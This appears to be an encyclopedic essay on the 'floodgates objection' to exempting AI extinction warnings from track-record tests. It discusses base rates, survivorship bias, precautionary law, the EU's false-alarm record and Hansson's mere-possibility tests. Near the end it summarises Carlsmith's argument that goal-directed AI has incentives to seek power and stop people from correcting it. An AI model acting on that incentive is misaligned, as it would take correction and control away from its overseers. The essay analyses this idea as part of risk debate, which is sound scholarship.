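# The floodgates objection: would relaxing track-record tests for AI catastrophe claims admit every doomsday claim?

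## Track-record tests and why unprecedented risks are said to be exempt

The floodgates objection is that if warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) are exempt from track-record tests, every other speculative doomsday claim must be exempt too. Sceptics often respond to the warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity by pointing out that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Some of those who fear AI reply that past predictions are no guide to an unprecedented disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it, so the AI warning should not have to pass a test of past performance. The floodgates objection is a response to this claimed exemption.

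In the AI case, the feared event is usually called loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining control. It could begin accidentally or intentionally, with one system or many. Not every loss of control would kill everyone, and the argument about track records mostly concerns those that humanity could not recover from.

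### Two forms of the test

A track-record test judges a warning by how often similar warnings, or the same forecasters, have been right before. One version takes the share of past disaster predictions that came true, called the base rate, as a starting estimate for the new prediction. The past predictions form a reference class, which is statisticians' term for a set of cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate.

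Choosing the reference class is the hard part. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example, which a reader reposted beneath an essay by the commentator Richard Hanania. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But on the dozen or so occasions when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, Alexander says, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. (The real history is surely messier.) Advanced AI would be a major invention and, if it came to exceed human intelligence, something like a successor species too. Choosing one figure over the other requires an argument, and Alexander's point was that making this argument is no easier than arguing about AI directly.

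The forecaster form of the test applies to the person who makes the prediction. Econlib (2017) described how Alexander scored his own forecasts at the end of each year. He had given each one a probability, so he could check whether roughly 70% of the things he called 70% likely had come true, and do the same for his other probabilities. A forecaster who passes is well calibrated. But the method needs many events with known outcomes. No living person can have a record of correctly predicting human extinctions, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have raised this difficulty as an objection to AI forecasts.

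Forecasts of events without a fixed date are hard to score, even when the events are survivable. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) attributes this to a form of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed some selection. In the textbook example, engineers inspecting damaged aircraft see only the damage that still lets a plane fly home. Similarly, anyone scoring forecasts of undated events today sees only the events that have already happened, which tend to be the early ones. In 2026, a warning that AI will end civilisation by 2100 can't yet be counted as right or wrong.

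### The argument from failed prophecies

The popular case against AI fears uses the base-rate form. Ben Landau-Taylor makes it at length in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Between the world wars, statesmen such as Stanley Baldwin expected aerial bombing to destroy European civilisation. After 1945 people feared that nuclear war would irradiate the whole planet, and in the 1980s that its smoke would blot out the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the belief that mass starvation and collapse would come in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added fears that raw materials would run out and pollution would run out of control, and people later feared that the planet would become too hot to live on. AI is the latest fear on his list. Landau-Taylor thinks that people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest, mostly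 without anyone having refuted the argument for it. He does not conclude that AI is safe. He says that each prediction needs evaluating on its technical merits, and that the many earlier predictions are a reason to insist on a complete argument.

Shorter versions of the track-record argument tend to be worse. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron says that catastrophic predictions about technology consistently overestimate the harm. Only two of his six examples are false alarms: the 1946 warning by Einstein's committee that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and the automation panic of the 1960s. In the other four, people dismissed new technology. A computer manufacturer saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, Clifford Stoll and Paul Krugman belittled the internet, and Steve Ballmer wrote off the iPhone. Those predictions also failed, but if anything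 they suggest that clever people underrate new technology.

Another argument is that people once feared coffee and it turned out fine, so AI will too. The blogger algon33 credits the AI researcher Yann LeCun with a comparison of this kind. In 2024 Alexander tried to work out what such an argument could mean. It might rely on a rule that technologies seldom go wrong, but people argue the same way from past fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. It might rely on a rule that the world never ends, but those were fears of mass death, not extinction, and mass death has happened several times, with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Or the coffee story might be meant as proof that alarms can be false, which it is, but that refutes only someone who was completely certain of doom.

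Alexander took more seriously the idea that the coffee story is meant to remind listeners of many other false alarms. But listeners can also remember dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. The reminder is useful only if false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and nobody has counted them. He also considered whether one case might be a small piece of evidence, like a single draw from an urn. It might be if somebody had picked coffee at random from all past scares. But an advocate who went looking for a false alarm and found one has told his audience almost nothing, since everybody already knew that there was at least one.

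Alexander acknowledges that people on his own side make the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. Using this story to argue that superintelligent AI is possible repeats the coffee argument in the opposite direction, with a mistaken denial instead of a mistaken fear as the evidence.

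These points are enough to dismiss the anecdote. They are weaker against a list like Landau-Taylor's, which attempts a survey, although he drew it from fears that became famous.

Another reply is that the prophets were often right. algon33 reviews the stock examples and finds that machines did put textile workers out of work, and that coffee houses did breed some revolutions, as monarchs had suspected they would. The alarmists misjudged how bad things would be and missed the benefits. Baldwin fits this pattern too. The bombers came, but by Landau-Taylor's figures the Second World War killed around seven percent of Europe, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. In the AI debate, this reply weakens the case for heeding extinction warnings nearly as much as it strengthens it, because a prediction of extinction is a prediction about how bad things will be, and past alarmists were poor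 at judging that.

### The case for the exemption

No list of civilisation-ending predictions could include one that came true. In the comments under Hanania's essay, one reader observes that no technology has ever killed us all, and another replies that this is just survivorship bias, because if one had, nobody would be around to discuss it. Someone objects that this reply "can be made for anything", which is an undeveloped form of the floodgates objection.

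The retort has a precise form. It treats probability as degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is, whether or not the event belongs to a series that anyone could count. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%, as Miron reports, he is stating his confidence and not a frequency. Bayes's theorem gives the rule for changing such a number in the light of evidence. In terms of odds:

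odds after = odds before × P(evidence | danger is real) ÷ P(evidence | danger is not real)

Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose the evidence is that humanity has never gone extinct. Anyone who checks the record must belong to a humanity that has survived so far, so the probability of finding no past extinction is 1 whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who began with odds of one to nine on the danger should keep the same odds.

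Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this reasoning to cosmic disasters. They argued that even if some process typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped by luck. They then looked for evidence free of this selection effect, and used the date the Earth formed. If sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Because the Earth formed late, some 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 99.9% confidence that such events strike a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. This limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

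Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, went further and argued that historical frequencies systematically understate dangers that can wipe out observers. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in only 5/55, or one in eleven, of past periods, while the true rate is one in two, which is 5.5 times higher.

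The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. Survivors have to infer the true rate of eruptions, and their long survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the correction for unseen catastrophes raises it, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. Thomas imagines a Martian historian whose existence never depended on the Earth's luck. She would count our survival as evidence of safety, and he argues that an Earthling with the same facts should do so too. The likelihood ratio can be far from 1. In a model by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that Thomas reworks, 200,000 years of human survival favours an extinction rate of one in 100 million per year over a rate of seven in 100,000 by a factor of a million.

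Thomas's argument seems stronger, though he concedes that his verdict depends on contested choices about what one's own existence is evidence for. If he is right, the survivorship point fails for asteroids and volcanoes. New technologies would still be exempt, for a simpler reason. Humanity was equally likely to survive the year 1500 whether or not advanced AI is lethal, because advanced AI did not exist then. The likelihood ratio here really is 1, regardless of who survives to observe the outcome, and the Martian would agree. *Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) describes the new man-made dangers as "threats we have no track record of surviving".

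The exemption for unprecedented risks weakens as a technology is used for years without catastrophe. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had about a 44% chance of surviving to 2026, compared with near certainty if they carried no such risk. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk that high. AI systems capable of permanently taking control have no such track record.

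Nor can anyone wait for a longer track record. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) observes that we formed our attitudes to risk by trial and error, from disasters that people survived and could learn from. A rule learned that way can be right almost every time and still be a bad rule. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger thezvi takes up Alexander's story of a night guard who learns to assume that every noise is the wind. If he hears a noise once a week and burglars come once in ten years, "it's the wind" is correct 519 times out of 520, but it is useless because his job is to catch the burglars.

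The guard's score leaves out expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Base Rate Is A Hell of A Thing*, a forum post, gives the example of a game that costs $1 and pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. The player loses seven times in eight, yet the expected gain is 0.125 × $50 − $1, or $5.25 per game. For losses, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the formula E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E], meaning that the expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. A record of false alarms is evidence only about the probability. The formula doesn't provide an agreed value for humanity's future, so someone still has to supply a figure for the average loss.

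### What failed predictions still show

The exemption covers fewer predictions than its defenders sometimes suppose. It applies to human extinction because no one could have observed a past one. Predictions of survivable disasters can still be checked, and their record is evidence of how well people foresee disasters in general. For example, Ehrlich's readers expected a famine in the 1970s that many people would have lived to observe, and it did not come.

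A record of false alarms is direct evidence about how reliable warnings are, and only indirect evidence about dangers. Suppose people raise the alarm over 90% of real dangers and 60% of harmless novelties. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a listener who starts at odds of 1 to 99 that a novelty is dangerous should move only to 1.5 to 99. If people raised the alarm over only 1% of harmless novelties, the ratio would be 90 and the listener would end up close to even odds. These figures are invented, but a history of false alarms is a reason to think the true rates are closer to the first pair. How close depends on the reference class, specifically on whether today's AI researchers form their fears the way the population forecasters of 1968 did.

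A discount of this kind applies to the bare fact that somebody is worried, and applies much less to an argument whose steps the listener can check. In 1950 Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lived fallout and, many people came to fear, kill everything on Earth. According to Landau-Taylor, the scenario was unsound because weather spreads fallout so unevenly that covering the whole globe is practically impossible. One could establish this by studying the atmosphere, without knowing how any earlier prophecy had turned out.

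## The floodgates argument, premise by premise

The complaint that the survivorship reply "can be made for anything" becomes a full argument once someone supplies the missing steps:

1. Track-record tests are what stops people from taking baseless doomsday claims seriously.
2. If warnings about AI are exempt from those tests because the disaster would be unprecedented, then by parity every warning of an unprecedented disaster is exempt too.
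3. There are indefinitely many such warnings.
4. Taking them all seriously is impossible or absurd.

Therefore nobody should grant the exemption.

Parity here means treating like cases alike, so anyone who relaxes the track-record test for AI catastrophe claims for a given reason must also relax it for every other claim the reason fits. The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, since it grants the opponent's claim and derives a conclusion nobody could accept. A sceptic can use it without knowing anything about AI, which is a large part of its appeal.

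Few critics write out every step of the argument. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the text of a debate speech by an AI researcher, comes closest. The speaker argued that people who accept claims on as little evidence as there is for AI catastrophe would also have to believe "lots of other pretty crazy-sounding propositions". One example was death at the hands of superintelligent aliens, which would also be terrible but is very unlikely and not supported by good evidence.

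Narayanan and Kapoor also use the example of aliens in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence. They conclude that governments should not base policy on anyone's numerical estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, which is a narrower claim than the floodgates objection.

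Philosophers and lawyers had the same dispute earlier over the precautionary principle, which says that people should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, since regulating and not regulating both carry some possible risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The political theorist David Runciman has made an objection closer to the floodgates one, that the principle gives no way to tell mad threats from sane ones.

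### What keeps baseless claims out

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read illustrates a mad threat with someone who fears that the Giant Pumpkin will wreak havoc on the Earth in revenge for some unknown slight. People dismiss this fear because they know what pumpkins are, without checking how often pumpkins have attacked before.

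Most baseless claims fail in this way, for reasons unrelated to any track record. A claim excused from one test must still pass the others. A new drug has no record of long-term use, but regulators still require laboratory results and clinical trials. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge design will stand before anyone has built it.

The critics of AI warnings accept this for other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as a legitimate existential risk, although no human has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises. They can extend that curve to impacts that nobody has observed, and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The speaker in the 2024 debate likewise accepts climate change and nuclear war as existential risks because they have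 "a proven threat model", although neither has wiped out humanity. The critics' underlying objection is that the AI warning has no comparable model. This is more serious than the floodgates objection, and answering it requires examining the AI warning itself.

Track-record tests are also poor at the job the argument gives them, because a forecaster who hugely exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports anything below 1%, and so turns a one-in-a-million danger into a one-in-a-hundred danger. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the questions concern very rare events. With a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that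 the forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the honest forecaster scores better. With the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. If both forecasters answered the same questions, a rough calculation brings the number down to about a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone will ever make.

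Track-record tests are easy to apply. An official who knows no physics can still notice that a preacher has named a date for the end of the world before, whereas checking a causal mechanism takes time and expertise. The first premise is more plausible if it is reduced to the claim that, without track-record tests, people could still reject baseless claims but would need more effort to do so.

Read thinks people can usually tell credible threats from mad ones by ordinary judgement, and that the difference is too basic to reduce to a formula. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which argues that a doubt needs grounds, and that someone who tried to doubt everything would never get as far as doubting anything. Ordinary judgement is enough for the pumpkin case, but it helps much less with AI, because sensible people disagree about AI. Read is less worried than some about a robot apocalypse.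 He expects climate change to cause a collapse first, which would end advanced AI too. Other, equally sensible people put AI at the top of the list. If the two sides can't say what they base their judgements on, neither can correct the other.

### What parity does and does not carry over

The parity premise is right about more than defenders of the AI warning tend to admit. If AI extinction is exempt from track-record tests because no one could have a record of past human extinctions, then extinction by alien invasion, a physics experiment, or an angry pumpkin is exempt for the same reason. A defender who wants to exclude these claims cannot do so by arguing that AI is unprecedented.

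But the exemption helps a claim very little, because it only stops a clean record from lowering the odds. Someone who puts the odds of an alien invasion this decade at one to a billion should keep them there. The claim remains improbable because of whatever made those odds so low.

Parity also doesn't excuse missed deadlines. The American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end on 21 October. He had already suggested 1994. Anyone can have a record of incorrect predictions of the end of the world, and Camping had one.

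Some critics want predictions that come due earlier. They say that if someone prophesied doom by asteroid, we would expect the prophet to know where in the sky to look for it, and we would check before moving into bunkers. People who fear AI reply that they have made such predictions. They expected machines with broad general abilities when many others thought these were impossible within a lifetime. This is a fair reply to people who doubted that progress, but it doesn't help against a forecaster who expected the same progress and a harmless outcome, because both have made the same correct predictions so far. Interim predictions can expose a prophet who knows nothing about the subject, but they may not separate two informed people who disagree only about the outcome.

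### How many claims there are, and what taking them seriously involves

There are indefinitely many conceivable doomsday claims, since anyone can make a new one by changing a detail of an old one. But people defend far fewer of them with arguments, and many of those are similar enough to consider together. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed tests for discarding what he calls mere possibility arguments, which rest only on the fact that something could happen. Even a short list may be too expensive to act on in full, as the economist William Nordhaus's list of catastrophes suggests, but that is a separate problem from having infinitely many claims to consider.

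Whether it is absurd to take every doomsday claim seriously depends on what "take seriously" means. It can mean investigating a claim, believing it, or paying for protection against it. The response to asteroids shows that governments can investigate a risk without doing the other two. After scientists found evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, governments funded surveys of the sky, which gave good reason to think that the near-term risk was small. Governments kept funding telescopes but did not take extreme protective measures, such as moving people underground.

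Investigating every claim that has a defender is tedious but possible. An analyst who spent an hour on each of a thousand claims would finish in twenty-five working weeks. Most claims would need less time than that, but a few would need years of work by specialists.

The exemption doesn't require anyone to believe the claims. Believing all of them would be absurd, and also incoherent, because humanity can go extinct only once. The probabilities that different causes will be the one to end humanity can't add up to more than 100%, so at most ten causes can each have a 10% chance.

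It is also impossible to protect fully against every claimed catastrophe, because money and attention are limited. But no one has to fund protection against a catastrophe just because the claim can't be dismissed on one particular ground.

The argument works only if "taking a claim seriously" means the same thing throughout, and it fails on all three meanings. If the phrase means investigating the claim, the consequence is bearable. If it means believing the claim or paying for protection, the consequence would be absurd, but it doesn't follow from the exemption. The speaker in the 2024 debate switches meanings, warning first that the low standard of evidence would force people to *believe* crazy propositions, and then that budgets and attention are limited, which is a point about spending.

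Narayanan and Kapoor object when governments use forecasts of AI extinction to impose burdens on people who have reason to reject them. They accept such forecasting as an academic activity and allow that it may help private companies. Their example of a burden is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would most affect the people and firms that benefit from open models. Their position amounts to a sliding scale, where a claim needs more support when its advocates ask more of everyone else.

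Those who warn about AI sometimes equivocate in the opposite direction. They first ask only for a hearing, because nobody can rule the danger out, and then argue that this uncertainty is enough to justify halting AI development. The floodgates objection succeeds against the second claim, because nobody can rule out an undiscovered danger in most other technologies either, and the same reasoning would justify halting those too. Advocates of a halt need a further reason why the uncertainty about AI is worse. Many give one, but their case then depends entirely on that reason.

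### Giving every claim a look

Some people who worry about AI accept the conclusion but deny that it is absurd. They think every claim of vast harm deserves some thought, and that a person may dismiss it only after understanding it a little. They expect this to be manageable because many claims are of the same kind. Someone who has thought carefully about one perpetual motion machine may ignore the next, and the same goes for religions and conspiracy theories. These dismissals are provisional. For example, a person might reasonably have dismissed the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory as a conspiracy theory, then reconsidered on learning that Wuhan had a laboratory that worked on such viruses.

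Many claims can also be set aside because nobody can do anything about the dangers they describe. An eighteenth-century reader who learned of supervolcanoes could not have used the information.

At least one defender of this position openly accepts its unwelcome implication that an ancient Egyptian with no better account of the world, and no way to find one, might have been rational to act as though the Egyptian gods were real.

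A bigger difficulty is that sorting claims into families and dismissing new members without examining them is itself a track-record test, since it judges a claim by how similar ones have fared. It only works if people agree on the families. Sceptics put AI extinction in the family of religious apocalypses, while people who fear it group it with cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one. This is the reference class problem again, and looking at every claim doesn't solve it. Looking briefly is still better than refusing to look, because no one would discover that a claim was in the wrong family without examining it.

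### Floodgates in law, and a prediction about institutions

The objection takes its name from an argument in law. Courts sometimes refuse a new kind of claim because allowing it would let in too many others. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver was lamed when a defective coach broke down. An English court rejected his claim because he had no contract with the man responsible for maintaining the coach. Lord Abinger reasoned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger, and even anyone on the road whom the coach had injured, and he saw no limit to the absurd consequences.

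Ninety years later, in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue a manufacturer over a snail that she said was in her bottle of ginger beer, though she had no contract with him. Many more people could sue after that, but they still had to prove that the defendant had been careless and that this had caused their injury, and judges continued to limit who could claim.

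Lawyers' floodgates arguments combine two points. The first is that a court that allows this claim has no principled way to refuse the next. The second is a forecast that courts will be overwhelmed. The numbered argument is of the first kind, and it fails because there are principled ways to refuse the next claim. The forecast could still be true, because an institution could be overwhelmed by bad claims even if it had good grounds to reject them. Officials may not draw the distinctions available to them, particularly under pressure from a frightened public. And if money and attention go to people who predict catastrophe, more people will predict it.

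Such a forecast needs evidence from institutions that have relaxed a standard of this sort.

### The European record

The European Union provides a partial test of the floodgates argument. It wrote the precautionary principle into its treaties in 1992, the same year that governments at the Rio Earth Summit agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is enforceable, and in 2018 the EU's General Court relied on it when upholding restrictions on several pesticides. Critics had predicted that it would produce a mass of regulation against trivial and imaginary risks, which is the floodgates argument applied to chemicals instead of doomsday claims.

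The European Environment Agency, which supplies the EU with environmental information, took up this forecast in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report on past hazards. The report has a point of view, since the agency describes the project behind it as an illustration of how damaging it can be to neglect or misuse the precautionary principle. An earlier volume, published in 2001, covered only dangers that people ignored for too long. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but found none of the replies suitable.

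To fill the gap, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 report, reviewed cases that others had called false alarms. It built on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and reports. They then compared each case with the current science, using reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

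A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if an authority had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. The phrase comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means 67% or more.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in about a third of the cases. One was acid rain, which critics had called harmless to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged spruce and fir forests at high elevations. In another third, including long-term mobile phone use, they considered the evidence unsettled.

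Some of the remaining cases failed because nobody had regulated anything. When a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Other cases failed because critics had considered only one of several possible harms, and others because removing one risk would have created another. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism, so in 1978 American regulators reduced the permitted amount instead of banning them.

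Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the journal article, argues that the method produced this result. According to Cox, the researchers classed many highly uncertain risks as real without demonstrated harm. They treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. They also counted a risk as real partly because no safe level of exposure was known. Rules like these can classify imaginary risks as real, so few false alarms are counted.

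The count has other weaknesses. Its standard of proof is uneven, because it counts an alarm that nobody has confirmed or refuted in precaution's favour. If half of the unsettled third turned out to be harmless and had led to regulation, the total would rise from four to about nineteen. Also, 4 out of 88 is the share of complaints that the researchers upheld, not the share of precautionary measures that were mistaken. Calculating the latter would require a count of all such measures, and we can infer little from the 4 out of 88 about the total number of mistaken measures.

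The evidence for the EU is weaker still. All four genuine false alarms were American decisions: the Agriculture Department's call to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, the warning label on saccharin in 1977, and the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to approve irradiated food. But the study drew its cases largely from American literature, so the lack of European false alarms among them is little evidence that Europe had none.

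The philosopher Daniel Steel reached a similar view by examining well-known examples of excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that in many of them no regulation had followed. Where it had, it was mostly limited in scope, did little damage and was fairly easy to reverse, like the saccharin label. This is some evidence that institutions filter alarms even when the public does not.

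False alarms look much more common when researchers count warnings instead of regulations. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 warnings about the health effects of technology, made between 1948 and 1971. Eighteen proved valid and thirteen did not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article about his findings in Resources. Hansen and Tickner took many of their cases from Mazur's work, so the two counts probably overlap. Part of the difference between them comes from the definition of a false alarm, since Mazur could count a warning as false even if no authority had acted on it. He also found that true warnings tended to differ from false ones from the start, coming more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions and less often from government agents or citizens' advocacy groups.

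Mazur takes the harm from false alarms more seriously than Hansen and Tickner do. In his view, false alarms waste money, frighten people, damage regulators' credibility, and make it harder for regulators to deal with the next danger. If he is right, a few conspicuous mistakes could harm an institution even if it never admits a flood of bad claims.

Officials made the worst mistake on Hansen and Tickner's list, the 1976 US influenza vaccination programme, without relaxing track-record tests. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Officials had a strong track record to rely on, since every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. An adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing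 it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disorder among them. By mid-December officials had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths.

Europe has had less trouble with the number of alarms it admits than with withdrawing measures once an alarm has faded. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, decided that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work under safeguards. Twenty years later one of the organisers, Paul Berg, and his colleague Maxine Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public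 health. Yet European legislation on genetically modified organisms kept for decades to principles that reflected the uncertainties of the 1970s. This went against the European Commission's 2000 statement on the precautionary principle, which required every application of the principle to start from as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and required officials to review each measure as new data came in.

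## Mechanistic plausibility: from "it could happen" to "here is how"

An institution can turn away baseless warnings only if its officials can recognise them. One way is to ask how the disaster would come about. The bare claim that AI could kill everyone gives an official nothing to check, but if the person making it lists five steps by which it would happen, the official can examine each of them.

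Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, looked at arguments that lack any such steps. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of very small devices. Enthusiasts hoped it would cure cancer, and critics feared self-replicating machines that would replace the human race. Risk analysts could offer little help, because their methods estimate the probability of well-defined events, such as a bomb going off by accident, and nobody knew whether anyone could ever build the machines in question. Hansson therefore examined the form of the arguments instead. A mere possibility argument runs:

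- A can lead to B.
- B would be bad.
- Therefore nobody should do A.

Enthusiasts use the same form of argument with a good outcome instead of a bad one. For example, they argue that tiny devices could clear the plaque from people's arteries, so we must develop nanotechnology. Hansson noticed that each camp clearly saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

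Some mere possibility arguments are sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head, about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. It is much less persuasive to argue that research on devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ should stop because they could turn out to be toxic after years of use. The devices could also cure people whom existing treatments can't, whereas the man gives up nothing by putting the pistol down.

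People can create an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything anyone does could start a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson thus accepts the third premise of the floodgates argument, that there are indefinitely many such warnings. But he argues that a possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to choose one over another, and he offers two tests for finding such possibilities.

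### Hansson's two tests

The test of alternative effects looks for an opposite outcome of the same action:

- A can lead to B, which would be bad.
- A can just as plausibly lead to B′, which would be at least as good as B is bad.
- Therefore the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

Nanotechnology could produce brain implants that control people's behaviour, but also implants that let disabled people move and feel again. Another fear was that armies could attack with flying robots the size of insects. Hansson replies that armies could equally use them to gather intelligence, and that countries may be less likely to go to war if they know what their rivals are doing. A critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't say which side wins, but he thinks the exchange is useful because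 both sides have to reveal their assumptions.

The test of alternative causes asks whether the bad outcome needs the action at all:

- A can lead to B, which would be bad.
- B, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without A.
- Therefore the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

Some critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. But the world already has such divides in sanitation, food technology and medicine, and whatever technology was funded instead would presumably create another. The test also weakens claims about benefits. Enthusiasts argued that nanotechnology could make desalination cheap, but nobody had outlined how, and biotechnology might get there first, so the possible benefit was a reason to fund research in general.

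In both tests, "just as plausible" covers cases where nobody can tell which outcome is likelier, so neither test rules out a warning once someone gives a reason to think its outcome is more likely than the alternatives. Hansson illustrates this with a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and reasonably answers that newspapers say the same of eggs, meat and milk. He has no answer when his friend replies that the dangers of those foods are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early.

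### An AI warning under the tests

The blogger Logan Zoellner puts the chance of doom at 2–20%. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he complains that many warnings come down to this argument: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, will be powerful; powerful systems can do unpredictable things; therefore AGI could doom us all.

This is a mere possibility argument, and it fails both tests. A powerful and unpredictable AI could also save humanity, for instance by finding a vaccine against a plague that would have killed everyone. Pascal's wager faces the same problem of opposite possibilities, which philosophers call the many-gods objection. There are also alternative causes, since governments and armies are powerful and unpredictable too, and humanity could die out without AI.

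The warning is stronger when it includes a reason specific to AI. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that a system that makes plans in pursuit of a goal will usually achieve more of it with more money, more computing power and less interference from people, whatever the goal is. The system therefore has an incentive to gain and keep power and, if people would reject its goal, to stop them from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

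The warning passes the test of alternative causes because that reason applies to systems that plan and not to bridges or vaccines. Alternative effects are harder to deal with. Even a well-supported account of how AI could do harm doesn't show how much good people would lose by going without it. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI risk again* that people who worry about AI underrate this loss. He says they assume a slowdown would only spread the same progress over a longer time. He worries that it would stop much of that progress, as he thinks regulation inspired by fears of nuclear disaster has done to nuclear power for seventy years. Answering him requires comparing probabilities on both sides, not just showing that harm is possible.

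### How good a mechanism has to be

Mechanistic plausibility is the degree to which each causal step from present conditions to the catastrophe is specified and supported. Steps can be specified without being supported, as when a novelist describes every stage of an alien invasion. Because plausibility comes in degrees, using it as a test requires deciding how much is enough, and philosophers writing about climate change have proposed several answers.

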